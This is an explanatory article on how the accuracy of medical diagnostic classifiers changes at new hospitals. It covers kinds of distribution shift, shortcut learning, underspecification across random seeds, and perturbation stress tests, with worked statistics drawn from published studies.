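# Stress testing diagnostic classifiers for use at new clinical sites

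## Why accuracy at one hospital may not hold at another

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray or blood results, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which developers fit to thousands of past cases with known diagnoses. The developers then test the program on other patients from the same hospital, and the results often look excellent. The program frequently makes more mistakes at a second hospital, where the scanners, patients and habits of recording a diagnosis are different. One response is to stress test the classifier before clinicians elsewhere rely on it. The tester deliberately changes the test data, for instance by imitating another scanner, and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses.

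### What a classifier returns and how testers score it

The classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and every patient who scores at or above a chosen threshold counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier marks positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it marks negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a pair of these values describes the classifier at only one threshold.

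The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but badly mislead a doctor who read the scores as risks. This error would show up in the classifier's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. A classifier can lose its calibration completely at a new hospital even if its AUROC stays the same.

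### The internal test and external validation

Developers usually divide the patients in their data into three groups. They fit the model on the training set, use a tuning set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and hold back a test set until the end. Evaluation on the test set is called the internal test. All the images of one person have to go into the same group, since otherwise the model could score higher on the test by recognising patients from the training set.

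An internal test gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further patients from the same source as the training patients, provided that the test patients are a random draw from that source and nobody has used them to make design choices. The estimate becomes more precise as the number of test patients grows. If a classifier is right about 90% of 1,000 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 88% to 92%. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, so if there are only 50 of them, an observed sensitivity of 90% has an interval of about 79% to 96%.

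Developers who return to the same test set after each revision gradually fit their choices to it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this can make the reported performance unrealistic over time. They add that patients seen after deployment arrive without a confirmed diagnosis, which makes a loss of accuracy hard to notice.

A classifier's accuracy can differ even between groups of patients at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.76 on its internal test. The AUROC was 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that overlapped with the first but ran almost a year longer.

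External validation tests a classifier on patients from a source that supplied no training data, usually another hospital. Unlike an internal test, it measures performance when equipment, patients and routines all differ from those behind the training data. The result applies only to the hospital that supplied the patients, and performance at a third hospital may be different again.

### Five kinds of shift

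Any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets later is a distribution shift, or shift for short. Write X for the image and Y for the diagnosis that goes with it. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of image and diagnosis at a site, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of images at a site. P(Y|X) is the probability of disease given a particular image, which developers train the classifier to estimate. If only P(X) changes, the correct probability for any image stays the same, and the main risk is that the classifier will misjudge kinds of images that were rare in training. If P(Y|X) changes, the same image has a different correct probability at the new site, so even a classifier that had learned the old probabilities perfectly would be wrong.

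Castro and colleagues refine this by adding a quantity Z, the patient's true anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly, and by asking whether editing the image could have changed the diagnosis label. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would stay the same however someone altered the photograph, because the disease causes the appearance, but a label of "suspicious" that a dermatologist assigns by eye could well change, because the appearance causes the label. The full distribution is P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z) for biopsy labels and P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X) for labels assigned by eye. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

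| Kind of shift | Where the label comes from | Factor that changes | Effect on P(X) and P(Y∣X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Either | P(X∣Z) | P(X) changes; P(Y∣X) generally changes too if the label comes from the disease itself |
| Case mix ("population shift") | The image | P(Z) | Only P(X) changes |
| Prevalence | The disease itself | P(Y) | Both change |
| Manifestation | The disease itself | P(Z∣Y) | Both generally change |
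| Annotation | The image | P(Y∣X) | Only P(Y∣X) changes |

Acquisition shift comes from differences in scanners, settings or measuring routines. For example, a team might train a model on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then install it at a clinic with a conventional 1.5-tesla machine. Such a shift can lower or raise performance. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on another's, after matching the two groups of images for age and for the share with pneumonia. Performance fell substantially when they tested on images from Philips machines, but improved when they trained on Philips images and tested on the other manufacturer's.

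A classifier may be less accurate at a hospital with a different case mix, which is the make-up of its patients by age, severity, other illnesses and route to care. When researchers applied a classifier for detecting neck fractures on CT scans to older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may explain the fall. It also rates the classifier study at high risk of selection bias because that study compared 50 patients with fractures to 50 without.

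Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, can differ greatly between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia labels on 34.2% of its chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center.

Manifestation shift means that the disease itself looks different in the body. Tuberculosis typically leaves cavities in the upper lungs, but in people with advanced HIV the cavities are often absent and the X-ray may look normal. A classifier trained at a hospital where few patients have HIV would have had little chance to learn that pattern.

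Annotation shift is a difference in how people assign the diagnosis. It explains part of the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH, because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Labels that do not come from the image have the same problem when sites confirm diagnoses with different tests. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026) includes a model for fungal infections that had an AUROC of 0.98 at a Korean university that confirmed diagnoses by laboratory culture, and 0.82 at another that used potassium hydroxide microscopy. The two patient groups surely differed in other ways too, so the label is only one possible explanation.

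Differences between hospitals don't always fit neatly into these categories. If a new hospital sees milder forms of a biopsy-proven cancer, a clinician would call this a difference in case mix, but the factor that has changed is P(Z|Y), as in manifestation shift. Shifts also tend to occur together. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and most of their X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

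The classification matters because some kinds of shift are much easier to correct than others. Castro and colleagues regard pure population shift as benign, because a predictor that is right at one site is also right at the other if the training data covered patients like those at the new site and the model was flexible enough. A change in prevalence can be corrected exactly if the tester knows the new prevalence. For annotation shift, they see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data, and manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

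Sample selection is a separate problem because the distortion comes from how the data are gathered, not from a difference between populations. Doctors order a biopsy only for skin lesions that already look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy-confirmed lesions leaves out most of the harmless moles that a screening clinic would see. When both the image and the diagnosis affect who gets into the dataset, selection can also create an association between them that does not exist among patients in general.

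### What a change in prevalence does to a positive result

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 20% have the disease, 180 of the 200 diseased patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result is correct 180 times out of 260, or about 69% of the time. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 2% have the disease, 18 of the 20 diseased patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result is correct 18 times out of 116, or about 16% of the time.

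This share is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π, Bayes' rule gives

PPV = Se·π / (Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π))

The classifier is the same at both hospitals, and its AUROC may be too, because AUROC is based on comparing one diseased patient with one healthy patient and does not depend on how many there are of each. Calibration, however, fails. If the classifier correctly assigned positive patients a 69% risk at the first hospital, that figure would greatly overstate the risk at the second, where the disease is rarer.

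A predicted risk can be corrected for the second hospital by rescaling its odds. A risk of 69% is odds of 2.25 to 1. The odds of disease before any test are 0.25 at the first hospital and about 0.0204 at the second, a ratio of 0.082. Multiplying 2.25 by that ratio gives odds of about 0.18, which is a risk of 16%. The correction is exact only if diseased patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. This condition fails when a hospital has many cases of a disease because severe ones are referred there, as often happens.

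Zech and colleagues tested a model trained on NIH data at the NIH and at Mount Sinai, setting the threshold for 95% sensitivity at each hospital. At the NIH, its AUROC was 0.750 and 1.5% of its positive results were correct. At Mount Sinai, its AUROC was lower, at 0.695, yet 40% of its positive results were correct. This improvement came almost entirely from the higher prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, since the share of correct positives was only slightly above the prevalence at both hospitals. The difference in prevalence also worsened calibration. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1 when observed frequency is plotted against predicted risk. The NIH model had a slope of 10.4 at Mount Sinai, and a model trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 at the NIH.

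### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but may not elsewhere, such as the typical contrast of one hospital's scanner. Training reinforces the use of any feature that reduces error on the training cases, and a scanner's contrast can reduce it as effectively as a shadow on the lung.

The study by Zech and colleagues is the standard historical example. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a neural network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources combined and 0.815 on the Indiana images. When the Mount Sinai and NIH test images were scored separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733, respectively.

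A model can do better on images pooled from two hospitals than on either hospital's images alone if it can identify which hospital each image came from. In the full collection, about 91% of the images with pneumonia were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it were from the NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first is therefore usually from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and the hospital alone is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the image and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

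The images contained information about their source hospital that a classifier could exploit. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

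To test whether pneumonia classifiers used such clues, the researchers built training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC was 0.641. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers controlled the composition of the data. Its main weakness is that the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia. The gap between internal and external results in the group with the uneven split is far too large to be due to chance, but the confidence intervals of the two Indiana figures overlap.

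Shortcuts also exist inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

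Some shortcuts would still work at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show the tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. Such a network might do well in external validation everywhere and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need a diagnosis. Two copies of a classifier can also score alike on the internal test while relying on different features, which researchers call underspecification.

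### How often performance falls

The most cited figures come from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. The studies had tested 86 image-based algorithms on both internal and external data. Seventy of the algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data. The loss was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

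The 81% is less striking than it looks, since chance alone would put about half of the external scores below the internal ones even if changing hospitals made no difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger losses. Each loss is on the scale of the measure the study reported, often but not always the AUROC, and Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because these measures varied. They found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. Publication bias may also make published losses smaller than typical ones, if developers tend not to publish disappointing external results.

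Later reviews also find that accuracy falls at new hospitals, but they disagree about how much. Suleman and colleagues covered January 2022 to June 2025 but included only six studies, in which the median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. A small change in AUROC can hide larger changes in sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold. In one of the six studies, a classifier for COVID-19 on CT scans ranked patients almost as well as before, with AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.90, but at the same threshold its sensitivity fell by more than four percentage points and its specificity rose by four.

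Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, reviewed 44 studies. Pooled sensitivity was 0.94 on internal test data and 0.85 on external data, while specificity was about equal (0.91 and 0.92). At these rates, a classifier misses 6 of every 100 fractures on internal data and 15 on external data. The two pools contain different studies and different products, however, so the gap does not measure how much the same classifiers' sensitivity changed. Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, discuss a single product, a commercial neck-fracture detector that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. One large study put its sensitivity at 89.8%, but a later evaluation in routine practice found 54.9%.

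Performance does not always fall on external data. In *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review from 2025, pooled sensitivity was 81% on internal tests and 82% on external ones, and specificity rose from 78% to 88%, though only four studies supplied the external figures. Results for Parkinson's disease vary widely. In the review *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026), one classifier of brain-wave recordings went from 99.7% accuracy to 99.9% on an outside dataset, while one that used speech fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78. A higher external score deserves some suspicion. Yu and colleagues mention leakage between datasets and unrepresentative external patients as possible causes, and Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on noisy labels may score well on an external set of clear-cut cases picked by a physician.

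Newer models have not clearly closed the gap between internal and external performance. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) reviews a related task, predicting whether a tumour will disappear with treatment. It finds that internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUROCs declined.

For many classifiers, nobody knows how much accuracy is lost at a new hospital, because measuring it requires data from another hospital's patients with confirmed diagnoses, and most developers never obtain it. Of 61 dental imaging studies in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026), two had tested their model on data from a different institution or region.

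## What a stress test is, and why it is run on several copies of a model

A stress test evaluates a classifier on inputs chosen or altered to check a stated requirement, for example that rotating a photograph of a mole must not change the result. Developers can use one to examine how a classifier behaves under conditions that the internal test leaves out, even if they have no patient data from another hospital. Careful testers run it on several copies of the classifier, all trained in the same way, because copies that score alike on the internal test can behave differently on the stress test.

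### Designing a stress test

Suppose a clinic with a cheaper camera wants to use a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The tester first writes down the required behaviour. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that this description include both the mechanism that may degrade the data and the performance measure that has to withstand it. Here the mechanism could be blur from the cheaper lens, and the measure could be sensitivity at the threshold the clinic will use.

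The tester then needs inputs on which the classifier might violate the requirement, and can either collect photographs from the cheaper camera or blur existing ones to the same degree. An ophthalmologist must still be able to confirm the diagnosis from a blurred photograph. If the blur hides the damage from the ophthalmologist too, a missed case is not evidence of a fault specific to the classifier.

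Before running the test, the tester sets a limit for failure, such as a loss of more than 3 percentage points of sensitivity. Otherwise, the tester could pick a limit that the classifier happens to meet. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a general catalogue of checks for AI systems, similarly requires testers to judge robustness against target intervals they established earlier and to justify their choice of interval.

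The last steps are to run the test and compare the result with the internal test, keeping the trained model, the threshold and if possible the patients the same. For example, a classifier might detect 360 of 400 diseased patients in the original photographs (90%) and 340 in the blurred ones (85%), missing 28 patients whom it detected before and detecting 8 whom it had missed. Because the patients are the same, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of 5 points runs from about 2 to 8 points. With two separate groups of 400 patients, it would run from about 0.4 to 9.6. Even the narrower interval includes losses below the 3-point limit, so the tester also has to decide in advance whether the observed loss alone decides the result or the whole interval must lie on one side of the limit.

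### Three forms of stress test

The usual classification of stress tests comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study led by Google researchers.

In a stratified performance evaluation, the tester divides an ordinary test set by an attribute, such as age group or camera model, and compares the same performance measure across the groups. This needs no new or altered data, but the groups may be small, and it can only cover conditions that already occur in the test set.

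In a shifted performance evaluation, the tester measures average performance on a dataset from a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in a specific way. The tester can apply a transformation T, such as added blur, to every test image x and keep its label y, so that (x, y) becomes (T(x), y). The tester can also collect new data under different conditions.

In a contrastive evaluation, the tester makes several matched versions of each image and checks whether the classifier's output changes between them when it should not. In the example above, the shifted evaluation shows a net loss of 20 patients, while the contrastive evaluation shows that blur changed the result for 36. The tester can also run a contrastive evaluation without confirmed diagnoses, as long as the alteration doesn't change the correct diagnosis.

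### Medicine has no agreed definition

Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, adopt these three forms for laboratory tests on animals but report a "lack of consensus" on which processes stress testing covers. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (2026), a review of AI that tracks tumours during radiotherapy, instead proposes four categories: changes in geometry, changes in image quality, deliberate attacks on the network, and checks of the explanations for its predictions. *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021) describes a related check, called "sanity tests", which developers would run after the internal test and before any clinical study to catch systems that score well for the wrong reasons.

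The word "robustness", which usually names the property under test, also has no settled meaning. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight concepts of robustness, including resistance to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels and a change of hospital. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless its developers say which change they tested.

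Xian and colleagues want developers of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, to write a specification for each task. In one example, the specification for a program that drafts reports on MRI scans lists scanners from the four leading vendors, variations in contrast and resolution, and common imaging faults. It also allows the program to refuse an image of very poor quality.

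They contrast this with tests that search for any harmful change within a mathematical limit, such as all images x′ whose distance from the original x satisfies ‖x′ − x‖₂ < ε. Such a limit is convenient for proofs, but many images within it would never come from a scanner. Common scanner faults are a better guide to the image problems a clinic will encounter. However, the proposal is a commentary and includes no experiment showing that classifiers that pass such specifications do better at new hospitals.

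Current practice falls short of this. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3% of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the datasets differ. Only 5.9% had been tested on shifted data, and 9.8% on data from external sites.

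*FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, is less specific. Its 2023 draft asks developers to define the likely sources of variation in the data early and to set out datasets, metrics and reference methods in an evaluation plan, but it prescribes no particular stress test. Recommendations that named specific methods drew the most criticism from the experts during drafting, and the organisers dropped them.

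### Underspecification

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Training twice with the same data and settings but different seeds produces two different networks, which usually score almost the same on the internal test.

Let F be the set of all models that a given architecture can represent. The risk of a model f is its average error on the training distribution P,

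R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The models whose risk is within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable risk form the set

F* = {f in F : R_P(f) ≤ min R_P + ε}.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different members of F*. The internal test cannot distinguish these models because it estimates R_P. This does no harm as long as all patients come from P, but the models may have very different error rates on another distribution.

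Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model memorises peculiarities of its training cases. Pacholec and colleagues explain that the internal test can reveal overfitting because the memorised details don't help with new patients from the same source. Every member of F* does well on those patients, so the test cannot reveal underspecification.

D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which the model that best fits the training distribution has to rely on a shortcut. A made-up example with two features shows the difference. One feature, a shadow on the lung, is a real sign of disease and is equally reliable everywhere. The other, the scanner's contrast, is correlated with the disease only in the training data. Half the patients have the disease.

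| Training data | Feature the model follows | Accuracy on the internal test | Accuracy where contrast is unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow is right for 90% of patients, and contrast always agrees with it | Shadow | 90% | 90% |
| Shadow is right for 90% of patients, and contrast always agrees with it | Contrast | 90% | 50% |
| Shadow is right for 80%, contrast for 90%, with independent errors | Shadow | 80% | 80% |
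| Shadow is right for 80%, contrast for 90%, with independent errors | Contrast | 90% | 50% |

When contrast always agrees with the shadow, training does not favor either feature. The seed may determine which one a network uses, and ten copies could score anywhere from 50% to 90% at a new hospital. When contrast is the more reliable feature, no combination of the two predicts better than contrast alone, so all well-trained copies use it and fall to 50%. The pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues resemble this second case, since the hospital alone ranked the pooled patients better than their network ranked patients within either hospital.

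The two failures need different remedies. If the copies' stress test results vary widely, the pipeline can produce a good model, and a stress test can help find it. If the best model for the training data has to use the shortcut, training more copies will not help, and the developer has to change the data or the goal of training, for instance by balancing the number of cases from each scanner.

Scatter between the copies' stress test results is strong evidence of underspecification, but a uniform failure does not prove that the best model must use the shortcut, because changing the seed explores only part of F*. Networks of one design may all rely on an easily learned feature such as contrast, even when a model that did not use it would fit the training data equally well.

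### Ten retinal models and a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training copies of a model that differed only in random seed, then comparing how much the copies' performance varied on the internal test and on a stress test. In one experiment they trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. The photographs came from five types of camera, and the training data contained none from the fifth type.

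On the standard test of 3,712 images, the ten models had nearly the same AUROC. On 287 images from the fifth camera type, their AUROCs differed more. Chance would cause some of this extra scatter, because the sampling error of a single AUROC is about 3.6 times as large with 287 images as with 3,712. But the scatter was wider than expected from the standard results. If the new camera made no difference to the scatter, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

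The researchers also looked closely at two of the ten models, whose calibration was nearly identical on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the fifth. A doctor at a clinic with that fifth camera type could get different risk estimates for the same patient depending on which of the two models the developer happened to release, and testing on the other four types would not have revealed the problem.

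This is good evidence that the internal test left behaviour on the new camera undetermined. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the camera itself, because clinics also differ in their patients and the fifth group may have been unusual in other ways. The result concerns disagreement between copies, so it gives no estimate of how much accuracy a typical classifier loses on a new camera. A later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), describes the models as products of a research pipeline that its developers had validated only on randomly held-out data. A commercial product would normally go through further checks.

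### Ten skin models and four skin types

The second experiment used ten models, again differing only in seed, that recognise skin conditions in photographs. The researchers compared accuracy across skin types II to V on a scale based on skin tone and response to sunlight. Overall accuracy was stable across the ten models, but accuracy within some skin types appeared to vary more.

Most of that extra variation could be sampling noise, since each skin type had fewer photographs than the full test set. The scatter was no greater than chance could explain for types II, III and V, but may have been for type IV (p = 0.03). The researchers were right to treat this analysis as exploratory, since four independent comparisons with no real effect have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The skin types were also uncertain, because trained laypeople had estimated them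 from old photographs. In their later summary, D'Amour and Heller give the skin result as much weight as the retinal one, which the statistics don't support.

Their evidence from outside medicine is firmer. They trained 50 copies of a standard network for recognising everyday objects and tested them on corrupted photographs. On some corruptions, performance varied orders of magnitude more between copies than it did on the clean test set, and a copy's result on one corruption did not reliably predict its result on another. The researchers also found underspecification in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records.

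### A result belongs to one trained model

A stress test therefore describes the particular trained model tested. A hospital about to install a classifier should test the exact version it will receive, and test again if the developer retrains it, even if the architecture, data and settings have not changed. The purpose of testing several copies is to find out how reliably the training procedure produces the required behaviour.

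A comparison of two architectures is equally fragile if each is represented by one copy. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, gathered published figures for medical imaging and found standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024, on measures that run from 0 to 1. They took 0.01 as typical. For models that outline organs or tumours, they calculated the uncertainty of a difference between architectures A and B as

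SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where SE_test comes from the limited number of test patients and each δ is the standard deviation between seeds. More test patients reduce SE_test but leave the other two terms as they are. If both δ values are 0.01, they contribute a standard error of 0.014 by themselves, so a difference of less than about 0.023 could not pass a one-sided test at the 5% level however many patients took part. In their simulations, which also covered classifiers, a convincing difference had to exceed 3 percentage points. The figures for scatter came from datasets of only a few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less of it on larger ones, except perhaps within subgroups.

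The seed matters much less for some models than for others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) retrained four chest X-ray models with three new seeds each. The standard deviation of AUROC was 0.001 or less for two models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth. The fourth model's AUROC was 0.616 in its first run and averaged 0.579 over the new seeds. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tested models that combine medical images and text, calibration error also depended heavily on the seed for some models and hardly at all for others.

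Both studies used only three seeds to measure the scatter. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the value observed in three copies. With ten copies, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

Even testing many seeds may not reveal the full range of behaviour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examined models that detect breast cancer cells in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a hospital outside that data ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained wide after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so differences in architecture and training settings must also have contributed.

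A developer with several copies can release the one that does best on the stress test. That copy's score will be somewhat too high, because it came first partly by luck, so the developer needs fresh data to estimate its real performance. Averaging the predictions of all the copies reduces the influence of any one seed, but D'Amour and colleagues do not regard it as a guaranteed fix. If most copies rely on the scanner's contrast, their average will too.

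## Altering images: brightness, blur, rotation and simulated scanner physics

The easiest way to stress test an image classifier is to alter the images from the internal test by a fixed rule, which takes very little computing. Researchers call such an alteration a perturbation, or a corruption if it always degrades the image. Changes in brightness, contrast or blur crudely imitate a different camera or scanner, so these tests mainly measure robustness to acquisition shift.

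### How a perturbation test runs

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, t the threshold for a positive result, and T_s an alteration T at severity s. For each of n test images, the tester computes both f(x) and f(T_s(x)), keeping the original label. The result usually takes one of two forms:

flip rate at severity s = (number of images for which f(x) and f(T_s(x)) fall on opposite sides of t) / n

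AUROC loss at severity s = AUROC on the original images − AUROC on the altered images

Most of the alterations are simple arithmetic on pixel values. A brightness change multiplies every value by the same number. A contrast change moves each value towards or away from the image's average. Gamma correction puts the values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and raises each to a power γ. With γ = 2, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25, while black and white stay unchanged. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a wider neighbourhood blurs the image more.

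Whether an altered image keeps its original label depends on what the image shows and how severe the alteration is. A mirror image of a mole shows the same disease, but a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the right, as in a rare condition called dextrocardia. *SwordBench* (2026) uses a standard set of corrupted everyday photographs with five severity levels, but leaves out the fifth because the object is often no longer recognisable.

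### Photographs of moles

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained neural networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles and confirmed that the networks did about as well as dermatologists. They then tested the networks on seven sets of images. Their most detailed results are for one model on 101 lesions that doctors had referred for remote diagnosis through a veterans' medical centre in San Francisco. They set the threshold at a 20.9% risk of melanoma, which gave the model about the same sensitivity as the dermatologists.

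Clinic staff often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles or distances. For 24 of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph (30%), the model classified some photographs as melanoma and others as harmless. Rotating or mirroring the photographs, or changing their brightness or contrast, reversed the result for 16 of the 101 lesions (16%). Across all the test sets, this share ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

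The repeated photographs are stronger evidence than the artificial changes because they show variation that a clinic produced, and nobody had to choose its severity. They also led to more reversals, but the 95% confidence intervals (21% to 41% for the photographs and 10% to 24% for the artificial changes) overlap, and the two counts cover different groups of lesions.

A lesion counted if even one version of its image reversed the model's result, so both percentages partly depend on how many versions were tested. The 16% is therefore not the chance that a single rotated photograph gets a different result. The median change in the model's risk estimates was only 0.014, so many of the reversals probably involved lesions already close to the threshold. They could still matter to a patient, since the way the nurse held the camera might determine whether the patient had a biopsy. Averaging the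 model's predictions over several altered copies of each photograph did not improve its AUROC.

Young and colleagues also checked calibration on the unaltered photographs. After they adjusted the model on development data, its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7% on the 101 lesions, but it was right about only 77.2% of them. With so few lesions, the 95% interval is wide, at about 68% to 84%, but it excludes 90.7%. This loss of calibration occurred between two collections of real photographs, so it is not a result of the perturbation test. The model was also about as confident on two types of skin growth absent from its training data as on melanomas, a problem that rotating photographs of moles would not have revealed.

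### A steady AUROC can hide changes in sensitivity

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, trained four kinds of neural network on 76,205 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They altered the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of the test images, each at six severities, and kept the threshold fixed. In most cases the AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity and the false-positive rate rose or fell together.

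A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that, before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased patients. At a threshold of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUROC is 0.92. If darker images lower every score by 0.5, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But specificity rises to 93% and sensitivity falls to 69%, so the classifier misses 31 of every 100 diseased patients instead of 16.

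The hospital could correct this by moving the threshold, but to choose the new one it would need local patients with confirmed diagnoses.

The size of the effect depended on the disease and the design of the network. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, had steadier error rates than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Much of that advantage came from earlier training on everyday photographs. A vision transformer that Islam and colleagues trained only on X-rays was much less stable.

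They repeated the tests on X-rays from a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, and saw similar fluctuations. But the AUROC differed between the two collections even without perturbations. For one of the convolutional networks, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.83 for recognising X-rays with no abnormality, and rose from about 0.87 to 0.89 for recognising fluid around the lungs. The perturbations mostly did not affect the AUROC, so they were little help in predicting either change.

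### Standard sets of corruptions

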